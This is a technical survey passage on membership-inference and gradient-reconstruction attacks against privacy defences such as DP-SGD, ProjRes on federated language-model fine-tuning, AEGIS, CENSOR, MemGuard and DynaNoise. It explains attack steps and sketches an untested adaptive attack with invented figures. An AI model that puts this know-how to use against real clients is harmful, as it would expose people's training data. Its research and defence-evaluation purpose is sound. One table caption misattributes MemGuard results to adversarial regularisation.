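The main BMIA experiments train the target models with ordinary SGD, and the attack would probably need changes to work against DP-SGD. Its Laplace approximation derives the spread of the weights from the shape of the loss, but σ and C set the size of the noise the developer adds, which acts on every layer. An attacker who ignored this noise would underestimate how much a non-member's score varies and flag too many non-members as members. Training several reference models with the same noise would avoid the problem, but would lose much of BMIA's reduction in computation.

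### Priors over the data

Data priors come mainly from research on reconstruction, in which the attacker tries to recover a record's contents from a gradient. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, work out the best possible attack of this kind. A participant in federated learning computes a gradient from a record x, the defence changes it at random, and the attacker sees the result g. By Bayes' rule,

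Pr(x | g) is proportional to Pr(g | x) × Pr(x).

Pr(x) is the data prior, and Pr(g | x) describes the defence. For DP-SGD, for example, Pr(g | x) is a Gaussian centred on the clipped gradient. The Bayes-optimal adversary outputs the image whose immediate neighbourhood has the highest total probability. Calculating this exactly is infeasible, so Balunović and colleagues start from a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase log Pr(g | x) + log Pr(x). Their prior favours images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

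Several earlier attacks are special cases with different assumptions. If the defence adds Gaussian noise, log Pr(g | x) equals the negative squared distance between g and the gradient of x, divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant. Maximising it therefore means matching gradients as closely as possible, as an ordinary attack already does. Modelling the noise helps only when the defence does something other than add Gaussian noise.

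They tested this on the first 100 CIFAR-10 training images, one at a time, searching separately for the best settings for each attack. The table shows how close the reconstructions came at the start of training, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is closer.

| Defence | Attack that models the defence | Matching by squared distance | Matching by direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
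| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.53 |
| Random half of the gradient set to zero, then Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 16.60 | 18.73 |

Against the second defence, an attacker who matches squared distances penalises the correct image for every entry that the defence set to zero. The adapted attacker knows that any entry may be pure noise, so they use an average of two Gaussians, one centred on zero and the other on the true value. An attacker who doesn't know which batches contained a record similarly has to allow for batches that didn't contain it.

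They also broke three defences that had no formal guarantee. One, Soteria, perturbs the gradient of a single layer. Their attack drops that layer's gradient and reconstructs the image from the others, and an attacker who doesn't know which layer it is can try each in turn. The attack worked best early in training, when the gradients reveal the most about the images.

The Bayes-optimal adversary reconstructs data, whereas a membership attacker already has the record and tests whether it contributed to the gradient. The model of the defence helps with both tasks, but a prior over the target record helps only an attacker who doesn't know its contents.

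### Choosing from a shortlist

The reconstruction attacker in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) sees every noisy gradient, knows all but one of the training records and has a shortlist of n equally likely candidates for the missing one. When every step uses the full dataset, the prior-aware attack runs the per-step membership test described earlier on each candidate, adds up the dot products over all steps and chooses the candidate with the highest total. Hayes and colleagues describe membership inference as the same problem with two possibilities instead of n.

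They also prove a limit on every attack of this kind. A blind guess among n candidates is right with probability 1/n. An attacker who has seen the gradients is right with probability at most equal to the true positive rate of the best membership test at an FPR of 1/n. With full batches, δ = 0.00001 and ten candidates, the Gaussian power formula gives a limit of about 16% at ε = 1, 36% at ε = 4 and 65% at ε = 8. With 1,000 candidates, the limits are 0.24%, 1.5% and 7.7%.

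Real attacks came close to these limits. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4, trained for 100 steps and gave the attacker ten candidates. When each record joined 99% of the batches, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. When each record joined 1% of the batches, the limit fell to about 20% and the success rate to about 15%. Without a list of candidates, reconstructing MNIST digits from the gradients began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000.

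Hayes and colleagues give two versions of the attack for random batches, where the attacker doesn't know which steps used the record. The first keeps only the largest dot products, as many as the number of batches expected to contain the record. The second computes each candidate's likelihood by multiplying the per-step likelihood ratios used to test membership when batches are random.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses the likelihood version in a harder setting, where the true record isn't on the shortlist. The candidates are 44,000 to 58,000 other images from the same source, and the attacker outputs their average, weighted by likelihood. This average minimises expected squared error if the true record comes from the same distribution as the candidates.

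A data prior can produce a plausible face even when the gradients reveal nothing, so Bourne and Allison compare each attack's error with that of the best guess from the prior alone. They also prove a lower bound on the ratio of the two errors. For models trained on photographs of celebrities with ε = 16, no attack can reduce the error, averaged over the population, below 51% of the prior-only error. The model was 96.1% accurate, about one point below a non-private one. The bound doesn't rule out a much closer reconstruction of one particular face. It is also of little use for judging membership inference, because an ε of 16 puts almost no limit on the TPR of a membership test.

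A data prior can still help a membership test in two ways. An attacker who doesn't know the rest of the batch can model the other records' gradients as a Gaussian, as the covariance-weighted score does, but this helps less as the developer adds noise. An attacker with an incomplete copy of the record, such as a hospital file missing one test result, can fill the gap with each plausible value, compute a likelihood ratio for each version and average the ratios.

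Averaging the likelihood ratio over plausible versions of an incomplete record weakens the evidence. With ten equally plausible versions whose gradients differ widely, the correct one has only a tenth of the weight, which lowers the log of the likelihood ratio by up to 2.3. For a member, the log-ratio with a complete record averages μ²/2, so μ has to exceed about 2.1 to make up for that loss. The loss is much smaller if the versions have similar gradients. Instead of comparing whole gradients, an attacker can also measure a projection residual, the part of a record's internal representation that lies outside the space spanned by the shared gradients.

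## Can attacks based on projection residuals be made to withstand noise?

The projection residual comes from ProjRes, an attack on federated fine-tuning of language models described in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In federated fine-tuning, participants, called clients, adapt one pre-trained model to a task using their own texts. To save computation, they often freeze the model and train only small added layers called adapters. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol but inspects what it receives. The attack needs a single gradient from one client and no shadow models.

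### How ProjRes works

At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In BERT-Base, a small language model, an embedding has 768 numbers, and the first layer of the adapter in the main experiments turns them into 384. The layer's weights, and their gradient, therefore form a matrix with 768 rows and 384 columns. For one embedding h, the gradient is

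h δᵀ,

where δ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's 384 outputs. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of h. For a whole batch the gradient is the sum of such matrices, so every column is a weighted sum of the batch's embeddings. ProjRes tests whether a candidate text's embedding could be one of them:

1. Run the candidate text through the shared model to get its embedding h at the adapter.
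2. Find the space spanned by the columns of the client's gradient.
3. Find ĥ, the point in that space closest to h.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the entries of h and ĥ. This total is the residual r.
5. Flag the text as a member if r is below a threshold, usually 0.01 or less.

For example, suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the batch contained only the embedding (1, 2, 2). Every column of the gradient would be a multiple of (1, 2, 2), so the member's residual would be zero. For a non-member with the similar embedding (2, 2, 1), the closest multiple would be about (0.89, 1.78, 1.78) and the residual would be 2.1. In BERT-Base, the embeddings of different texts point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.91 and 1. The differences are small in each of the 768 entries but add up to a residual of about 100.

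The test uses the direction of each record's gradient, not its length, so a text that the model already fits well still has a residual of zero as long as its gradient isn't exactly zero. Clipping doesn't change this, since it leaves the gradient's columns in the same space.

The method does need a small batch. Deng and colleagues show that an exact test on a layer with n inputs and m outputs requires the batch to contain at most m embeddings, and fewer than n. In larger batches, the span of the gradient either can't contain all the embeddings or fills the whole space, in which case every text has a residual of zero.

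### Results without a defence

The table gives the AUC for batches of 16 texts, when each client trains adapters and sends the gradient of one batch.

| Model | CoLA (short sentences) | SST (film-review sentences) | Yelp (tips) | IMDB (full reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
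| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

None of the seven earlier attacks in the comparison had an AUC above 0.75 in any of these settings. ProjRes is weakest on IMDB because the long reviews put many embeddings in each batch. The Yelp tips are short on average but vary in length, and the model pads every text to the length of the longest in the batch.

Each AUC comes from 100 members and 100 non-members, which is too few to measure a TPR at a 0.1% FPR. At thresholds between 0.0005 and 0.01, the attack found every member on CoLA and 84% of members on Yelp, with no false alarms on either. With 100 non-members, zero false alarms is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 3%.

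Large batches weaken the attack gradually. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUC stayed at 1.000 for batches of up to 64 SST sentences, whichever layers the client trained. With 1,024 sentences, it was 0.637 for an adapter with 2,560 outputs and 0.958 for LoRA, another add-on layer, with the same number of outputs. A batch that large contains far more than 2,560 embeddings, so the exact test fails, but ProjRes can still rank members above non-members. Deng and colleagues attribute the adapter's lower AUC to its activation function, which switches some outputs off and removes their columns from the gradient.

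ProjRes also assumes that the server receives each client's gradient separately, after one training step. If a client took several steps before reporting, the server would receive a combination of gradients computed at different parameters. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only the sum over all clients, would mix many clients' embeddings. Deng and colleagues leave it out because they consider its overhead too high for this kind of training.

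### What noise did to the attack

Deng and colleagues tested differential privacy on BERT-Base with the CoLA dataset, using a clipping bound of 1 and σ from 0.01 to 1.5. The table gives the AUC at different points in training. Their main test is at the middle stage, which seems to be after ten epochs.

| σ | Stage | Batch of 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | After 1 epoch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.848 |
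| 0.01 | Main test | 0.551 | 0.797 | 0.996 | 0.943 | 0.863 |
| 0.01 | After 20 epochs | 0.760 | 0.633 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.828 |
| 0.1 | After 1 epoch | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.537 |
| 0.1 | Main test | 0.582 | 0.568 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.524 |
| 0.1 | After 20 epochs | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.490 |
| 1 | Main test | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.522 | 0.507 |

With this many trials, the AUC of random guessing has a standard error of about 0.04, so values below about 0.58 are hard to distinguish from chance.

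At σ = 0.01 the attack usually works, and the model's accuracy falls from 91% to 84%. At σ = 0.1 the attack does little better than chance, except on very small batches in the first epoch, but the noise also makes the model useless. Its accuracy is 51% on a task with two possible answers, and its loss of 0.71 is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving both answers equal probability. Larger batches would average out more of the noise, so private fine-tuning might work better with them than it did here.

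Deng and colleagues write in their abstract that ProjRes "remains effective even under strong differential privacy defenses". These results don't support that. The paper gives no ε, but it is easy to calculate for a batch of one text. With δ = 0.00001, one step has an ε of about 5,400 at a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.01, 92 at σ = 0.1 and 4.4 at σ = 1. Only the last limits an attacker much, and at that noise level ProjRes was no better than guessing.

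For larger batches, ε also depends on whether the client adds the noise to the sum of the clipped gradients or to their average, which the paper doesn't specify. Averaging 16 gradients shrinks each record's contribution by a factor of 16, so noise of 0.01 on the average is equivalent to a noise multiplier of 0.16. The paper also doesn't state whether clipping applies to each record's gradient or to the batch's.

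The AUC of 0.551 for a single text at σ = 0.01 is odd, because one text should be the easiest case. The model may have fitted the text so well that its gradient was tiny compared with the noise. That would explain why the attack was perfect after one epoch and poor later, but not why the AUC was 0.996 for batches of four at the same stage, where each member's gradient should be no larger. Deng and colleagues don't discuss the result.

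They also tested gradient pruning, in which the client sends only the largest entries of its gradient. Sending the top 1% reduced the attack's AUC for batches of 16 to 0.537 and left the model's accuracy at 87.6%. Noise of 0.01 was a worse defence on both measures, with an AUC of 0.863 and an accuracy of 84.1%. But pruning has no formal privacy guarantee, and these results are for the original attack, which doesn't account for the missing entries.

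### A sketch of a noise-aware version

Deng and colleagues propose future versions of ProjRes that account for clipping, noise or adversarial regularisation, perhaps with statistical priors or a Bayesian model of the residuals. The version below is an untested sketch built from standard components, and its numbers are invented.

The noise does its damage by filling the gradient's column space. Without noise, the gradient of a ten-word sentence spans roughly ten directions. With noise, all 384 columns become independent, and they span half of the 768 dimensions. A random vector then leaves only half of its squared length outside the space. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise on each entry and θ the length of the member's gradient in this layer. In the simple case of one embedding, the share of a member's squared length that stays outside is about

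(1 − m/n) / (1 + θ² / (n s²)).

If a clipped gradient of length 1 spreads evenly over the 24 weight matrices of BERT-Base's twelve adapters, θ is about 0.2. The share outside is then 33% at s = 0.01 and 49.7% at s = 0.1, compared with 50% ± 2.6 points for random vectors. Ranking texts by their residuals should therefore still work at the lower noise level and fail at the higher one. The fixed threshold of 0.01 fails at both, because no text's residual is close to zero once noise is added.

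A noise-aware attack could go as follows:

1. If the client keeps σ secret, estimate s from the gradient's smaller singular values, which contain almost nothing but noise.
2. Keep only the directions whose singular values exceed s(√n + √m), the largest value that pure noise normally produces. For this layer the edge is about 0.47 at s = 0.01 and 4.7 at s = 0.1.
3. Subtract the average embedding of some public texts from the candidate's embedding, to remove the part that nearly all texts share.
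4. Measure the residual outside the directions kept.
5. Measure the same residual for public texts that the client doesn't hold, to learn how non-members behave. For members, compute the gradient of other public texts at the shared parameters, clip it, add noise of the same size and measure their residuals. The server already has the parameters, so this takes no training.
6. Fit a distribution to each group, with a normal-inverse-gamma prior to steady the variances where there are few comparable texts, and take the likelihood ratio.
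7. Add the logarithms of the ratios over all adapters and rounds, and set the threshold on the public texts.

Step 2 is a poor choice for membership inference. A real signal lifts a singular value above the edge only if its strength exceeds s(nm)^(1/4), which is 0.23 at s = 0.01 and 2.3 at s = 0.1. Suppose that 5% of each embedding's squared length is particular to the text and the rest is common to all texts. A member's gradient of length 0.2 then has a strength of only 0.045 in the direction that distinguishes it, so the filter removes that direction even at the lower noise level. Filtering suits an attacker who must discover unknown directions to reconstruct data, whereas a membership attacker already knows which direction to test.

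The attacker can therefore skip the filter. Let e be the candidate's embedding after step 3, scaled to length 1, and G̃ the noisy gradient. The score

Q = ‖eᵀG̃‖² / s²

measures how much of the gradient lies along e. For a non-member it follows a chi-squared distribution with 384 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 384 and a standard deviation of 27.7. Membership adds 0.05 × θ² / s² on average, which is 20 at s = 0.01 and 0.2 at s = 0.1.

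The server can do better still if it knows the text's label, because it can then compute δ as well as h, and so the candidate's whole gradient. It can then run the one-step test for DP-SGD along e, where other texts contribute little. The table compares the two scores over the first layers of the twelve adapters in a single round.

| Noise s | TPR at 1% FPR, using the embedding only (Q) | TPR at 1% FPR, using the whole gradient |
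|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57% | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The biggest improvement therefore comes from abandoning the residual once there is noise. The residual ignores δ, which does no harm when the gradient is exact but weakens the attack a lot when it is noisy. Priors help less, because the non-member distribution of Q is known exactly when the noise is Gaussian and s is known, so there is little variance to estimate. A prior is more useful for things the server can't compute, such as a missing label or the effect of other texts that resemble the candidate.

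None of these changes can exceed the limit set by differential privacy, because they are all post-processing. At σ = 1, an attack can identify at most 9.2% of members from one round at a 1% FPR. The attacker would use the sum in step 7 to combine evidence from further rounds.

The sketch implies that Q would be almost useless at σ = 0.1, but ProjRes had a perfect AUC on single texts after one epoch at that noise level. Either the early gradients were much more favourable than assumed here, or the noise was smaller relative to the clipped gradient than σ suggests.

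### Other subspace attacks under noise

Research on reconstructing images from gradients uses the same geometry, and some of it has tested noise. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) adds a penalty to ordinary gradient matching for candidate images whose internal representations leave the space spanned by the gradient. A stricter version of the attack divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives a weighted average of the layer's inputs, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. The division amplifies noise when the bias gradient is close to zero, so the attack gives those neurons less influence.

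The attack uses the batch size to decide how many directions to keep. Without noise, an attacker can usually infer the batch size from the rank of the gradient, but noise hides the rank, so the attacker may guess wrong. For a true batch of 16 images, one version of the attack produced reconstructions with a perceptual distance from the originals (lower is closer) of 0.077 with the right batch size, 0.307 when it assumed 12 and 0.053 when it assumed 32. The last figure counts only the best 16 of the 32 reconstructions, which assumes that the attacker can recognise the poor ones. If so, an attacker who is unsure of the batch size should guess high.

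For the noise tests, Bouros and Liavas clipped gradients at C = 1, used batches of 32 and chose noise multipliers between 0.00046 and 0.0082. They added noise only to the gradients under attack and did not train the models privately. They could still recognise at least some images at σ = 0.0046 for a small fully connected network and at σ = 0.0026 for VGG-16, a large image classifier. For VGG-16, the noise had about 32 times the energy of the gradient. The images remained recognisable because the noise spreads over all the model's parameters, while the useful signal sits in a small space that the attacker can estimate.

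The subspace attacks generally withstood noise better than the older ones, but every noise level here is below the 0.01 that ProjRes mostly withstood. Formal privacy guarantees at such levels are practically meaningless. Bouros and Liavas also describe TIGER, a June 2026 attack on language models that combines subspace information from several layers and is more robust to noise. It reconstructs text and doesn't test membership, but it supports adding up evidence across layers.

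### Defences that hide the subspace

*AEGIS* (2026) proposes a defence against DAGER, an attack that applies a residual test to every word in the vocabulary. The test checks whether a word's embedding lies in the space spanned by the gradient of an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Recovering a client's words also reveals membership, so a defence against DAGER is relevant to membership inference too.

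Noise without clipping gave uneven protection against DAGER. Reconstructions were scored by ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 on the gradients of LLaMA-2-7B, the score was 0.51 on encyclopaedia text and 0.05 on film reviews. At 0.1, the noise made training a small model on film reviews unstable. These noise values aren't scaled to a clipping norm, so they aren't comparable with the σ in the ProjRes tests.

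AEGIS protects against word leakage by freezing the attention layers, so that they have no gradient, and adding noise to the gradients of the word embeddings and feed-forward layers. For the feed-forward layers, the client keeps a fraction ρ of the true gradient and sets the noise in proportion to the average size of the gradient's entries. This aims to push the signal's singular values below the noise edge. For GPT-2's 768 × 3,072 feed-forward matrix, the edge is about 83 times the average entry size when the noise's standard deviation equals that average.

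This is a design rule and not a theorem, and some gradients will break it. If a single direction dominates the gradient, its singular value is at least 1,536 times the average entry, because that is the square root of the number of entries. Keeping 30% of the gradient leaves a signal of at least 461, far above the edge. The adaptive tests in *AEGIS* point the same way. They aimed DAGER at the feed-forward gradient, with ρ = 0.3:

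| Model | No defence | Freezing and embedding noise only | All three protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.166 | 0.292 | 0.036 |

The extra noise worked on the larger model but made no difference on the smaller one. Later tests used ρ = 0, which lowered the score to 0.02 or 0.03 on both. With ρ = 0, the server receives pure noise for those layers, so any attack on them must fail. The client trains with the same masked gradient, so those layers also learn nothing from the data. The tests therefore don't show whether AEGIS could withstand an attacker who filters the noise while the layers are still learning. The paper acknowledges that the defence has no differential-privacy guarantee and may not stop attacks that use robust denoising.

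Another attack, GRAB, searches for text whose gradient matches the observed one and doesn't rely on the subspace. Against AEGIS on GPT-2, its word overlap fell from 0.66 to 0.28 on film reviews, but only from 0.53 to 0.46 on encyclopaedia text. Each figure comes from only a handful of sentences. A client who trains only adapters would also face a harder choice than in these experiments, because freezing the adapters or replacing their gradients with noise would end the training.

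*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient. For each layer, the client draws a random update, removes the part that points along the true gradient and rescales the rest to the true gradient's length. The client does this 20 times and sends the version that lowers the loss most. In tests where attackers tried to reconstruct single images, the defence did much better than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the reconstructions scored 30.4 decibels without a defence, 26.7 with noise and 11.0 with CENSOR, where higher means closer to the original.

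ProjRes would probably fail against CENSOR too, because the columns of a random update contain almost no information about the batch. But CENSOR's algorithm suggests a simple adaptive attack when a client trains on one record at a time, which is the default setting in the experiments. The server computes the candidate's gradient and checks, layer by layer, whether the update it received is perpendicular to that gradient and has the same length. The true record would pass both checks, apart from rounding errors, and a different record almost never would. This is a deduction from the published algorithm, not an experimental result. With larger batches, the server would need the gradient of the whole batch, which it usually can't compute.

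The published algorithm can also leave the gradient unprotected, because it starts with the true gradient as its best candidate and replaces it only when a random update lowers the loss. If none of the 20 attempts lowers the loss, the client sends the true gradient.

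## Does adversarial regularisation protect members once the attacker knows about it?

Adversarial regularisation trains a classifier to defeat a simulated membership attacker. It is meant for finished models that outsiders can only query. It has no formal guarantee, so it is useful only if it also works against attackers the developer didn't simulate.

### The objective

Nasr and colleagues set out the defence in 2018 as a game between a classifier f and an attack network h. The network h receives the classifier's prediction for a record, together with the correct label, and outputs the probability that the record is a member. The game needs the training set D and a reference set D′, which holds records from the same population that the classifier doesn't learn from. The attack network's gain is

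G(f, h) = ½ × (average of log h over D) + ½ × (average of log(1 − h) over D′).

The gain is 0 for a perfect attacker and about −0.69 for one that always answers 50%. The developer then looks for the classifier that minimises

L(f) + λ × max over h of G(f, h),

where L is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets how much privacy counts against accuracy. Training alternates between the two networks:

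1. Draw a batch of members and a batch of reference records, and adjust h to raise its gain. Repeat this k times.
2. Draw a fresh batch of members, and adjust f to lower its loss plus λ × log h.
3. Return to step 1.

Step 2 penalises the classifier whenever h confidently identifies a member. Nasr and colleagues argued that, if h is flexible enough and is always trained to its optimum, the game ends when predictions on members and non-members have the same distribution, so even the best attacker can only guess. They concluded that no adversary could improve on the attack the developer had anticipated.

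Their 2018 results seemed to confirm this. Texas100 contains hospital discharge records in 100 classes, one for each of the most common procedures. AlexNet and DenseNet are image classifiers.

| Data and model | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, defended | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 51.6% |
| Texas100 | 51.9% | 47.5% | 63.0% | 51.0% |
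| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 51.0% |

The defence also needs a lot of spare data. On Purchase100, with 20,000 training records, a reference set of 1,000 records left attack accuracy at 59.2%, and lowering it to 51.6% took 20,000. A developer with that many spare records could add them to the training set instead, which also tends to weaken membership attacks.

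### Why the reported attack was too weak

An attacker can always use a very simple rule, which is to flag every record that the model classifies correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. On an equal mix of members and non-members its accuracy is

½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy).

The defended Purchase100 model had a training accuracy of 92.2%, so the gap attack is right 57.9% of the time, compared with the 51.6% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The same calculation gives 53.8% on Texas100, 61.4% on AlexNet and 56.4% on DenseNet. Even without the defence, the attack network was right only 53.2% of the time on AlexNet, compared with about 77% for the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a routine check, because an attack that does much worse leaves out something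 obvious.

Nasr and colleagues trained the attack network on the defended model's own predictions for 5,000 known members, a quarter of the Purchase100 training set, so its poor performance wasn't due to a lack of information about the defence. But they measured its accuracy as the average probability it gave to the right answer. A network that gave every member a 52% probability of membership and every non-member 48% would score 52% on this measure, although a cut-off at 50% would classify every record correctly.

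A deeper problem would remain even with a perfect attack network. The formal objective allows h to use the record, but the implemented network receives only the prediction and the label. It can therefore compare members with non-members of the same class, but it can't test whether a prediction is unusual for one particular record, which LiRA does.

In an extreme invented example, half of the records in a class are easy and half are hard. An easy record scores φ = 4 as a non-member and 2 as a member, because the penalty holds down the confidence on members. A hard record scores 2 as a non-member and 4 as a member, because the model has memorised it. Half of the members and half of the non-members therefore score 2 and the rest score 4, so h can do no better than guess. An attacker who learns from shadow models which records are hard can still identify every member.

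### Simple thresholds did better

Song and Mittal replaced the attack network with thresholds in 2020. Their attacker trains shadow models with the same defence, chooses a separate threshold for each class from the shadow models' predictions, and applies those thresholds to the target. One attack uses the confidence in the correct class. Another uses what they call modified entropy,

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i),

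where p_y is the confidence in the correct class and the sum covers all the others. Ordinary entropy measures only how undecided a model is, so it is zero for a prediction that is certain and right and also for one that is certain and wrong. The modified version is zero for the first and infinite for the second.

Song and Mittal also compared the defence with early stopping. They saved the undefended model after every epoch and picked the version whose test accuracy was closest to the defended model's. The last column gives the better of the two threshold attacks.

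| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy reported in 2018 | Gap attack | Best threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | No defence | 80.9% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100 | Adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100 | Early stopping | 76.4% | – | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Texas100 | No defence | 52.3% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Texas100 | Adversarial regularisation | 46.4% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
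| Texas100 | Early stopping | 47.9% | – | 55.7% | 59.5% |

Adversarial regularisation reduces attack accuracy by about eight or nine points, compared with the 12 to 16 first reported. Stopping training early gave almost the same reduction for a similar loss of model accuracy, and it needs no attack network or reference set. On these two datasets, most of the benefit seems to come from the model fitting its training data less closely, rather than from training against an attack network. Song and Mittal did not repeat the comparison on CIFAR-100.

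Setting a separate confidence threshold for each class also made the attack more accurate. On the defended Texas100 model, accuracy rose from 55.5% with a single threshold, which was hardly better than the gap attack, to 58.6%. Per-class thresholds are still much coarser than calibrating each record separately.

### Attacks that use only the predicted class

The simulated attacker reads confidences, so a natural adaptation is to ignore them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a linear model with two classes, weights w and offset b, the rescaled confidence φ that LiRA uses equals w · x + b. The distance from the record to the boundary is

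distance = φ / ‖w‖,

so an attacker who can measure the distance knows the confidence up to a constant. In a deep network the relationship is only approximate. It holds well enough because training tends to push the boundary away from members.

The attack on one record runs as follows:

1. Start from an input that the model puts in a different class.
2. Move along the boundary towards the record, asking only for the predicted class, until the closest misclassified point is found.
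3. Flag the record as a member if that point is further away than a threshold set on a shadow model. A record that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

The distance attack took about 2,500 queries per record, which would have cost about 25 cents at the time. A simpler version adds random changes to the record and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. On an undefended CIFAR-100 model, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used all the model's confidence scores and 83.5% for the gap attack.

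Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images with adversarial regularisation, and tuned the defence until a confidence-based attack came within 3 points of chance. The label-only attacks did far better, because the defence had barely narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. However, they never did more than 3 points better than the gap attack, which guesses that correctly classified examples are members, so the defence did remove most of the signal beyond whether the model's answer was correct.

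Adversarial regularisation lowered test accuracy from 49.7%, for an undefended model trained on the same number of images, to between 45% and 20%, depending on λ. Accuracy was below 35% whenever λ was 3 or more. Training sets this small cause severe overfitting, which favours the gap attack, so the results probably overstate what the same attack would gain on a model trained on all 50,000 images.

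Narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy does not always protect members either. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on shifted copies of each picture, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and confidence-based attacks weakened. But an attack that queried the same shifted copies got stronger, because the model had learned to recognise them too.

### Changing only the answers

Some defences leave the model alone and alter what it returns. The best known is MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, built around another simulated attacker:

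1. The defender trains its own membership classifier on the model's confidences.
2. For each query, the defender searches for the smallest change to the confidences that makes this classifier output exactly 50%. The top class must stay the same.
3. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.
4. The random choice depends on a hash of the query, after rounding, so that repeating a query brings the same answer.

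Jia and colleagues added step 4 to counter an attacker who averages repeated answers. They also tested two attacks adapted to the defence, one that rounded every confidence to one decimal place and one that trained the attack classifier on altered confidences. On a dataset of places people had visited, no attack did better than guessing when MemGuard's average distortion was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2.

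The model behind that result had 100% training accuracy and 60.3% test accuracy, so by the formula the gap attack is right about 70% of the time. MemGuard can't affect this attack because step 2 preserves the predicted class. Song and Mittal's confidence thresholds reached 69.1% on the same kind of data and 74.1% on Texas100, compared with the 50.1% and 50.3% that Jia and colleagues had reported. Song and Mittal point out that four of the six original attacks did not account for the defence, and that the other two did not use the exact noise-generating algorithm.

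The next table, from Choquette-Choo and colleagues, shows that adversarial regularisation does not affect label-only attacks. Their label-only attack here flips random entries in a record and makes 10,000 queries.

| Data | Confidence attack, undefended | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, undefended | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
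| Purchase100 | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Adversarial regularisation is better than MemGuard because it changes the model and therefore its decision boundary. HAMP's output step, which scrambles confidences, has the same weakness as MemGuard, but HAMP also changes the training.

### DynaNoise and the untested attacker

A more recent defence of this kind is DynaNoise, which Forough and Haddadi proposed in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* in 2026. It works on the logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into confidences. For a model with K classes and confidences p, it does the following:

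1. Compute R = 1 − H(p) / log K, where H is the entropy. R is close to 1 when the model is very sure and close to 0 when it is undecided.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each logit with variance v₀ × (1 + aR), so that confident answers receive more noise.
3. Divide the noisy logits by a temperature T greater than 1 and convert them to confidences. This makes every answer look less certain.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the accuracy of a simplified LiRA fell from 61.0% to 53.4%, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%.

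Forough and Haddadi did not test an attacker who averages repeated queries. They assume such queries are rare or forbidden, and suggest storing answers or limiting queries as a remedy. They also exclude label-only attacks. No attacker rebuilt the noise rule, because the shadow models never had the defence. Their version of LiRA used three shadow models and fitted one pair of Gaussians to the pooled losses of all records, so it lacked the per-record calibration that makes LiRA strong. It did slightly worse than a fixed confidence threshold on CIFAR-10 without any defence.

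The published rule suggests that an adapted attacker would do much better. Step 3 hides nothing, since the attacker can reverse it:

T × (log p_i − log p_j) = noisy logit of class i − noisy logit of class j.

Suppose a model with two classes has a logit difference of 4 on a member and 2 on a non-member. At temperature T = 1, the confidences are 98% and 88%, and a threshold of 90% separates them. At T = 2 they become 88% and 73%, so both fall below the old threshold and the attack appears to fail, but a threshold of 80% separates them again.

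This may explain much of the reported protection. The confidence attack tested used a fixed threshold of 90%, and when Forough and Haddadi varied the settings, temperature weakened the attacks far more than the two noise settings did. On SST-2, a two-class set of film-review sentences, four of the six attacks scored exactly 50.00% against DynaNoise, which is the score an attack would get by giving every record the same answer.

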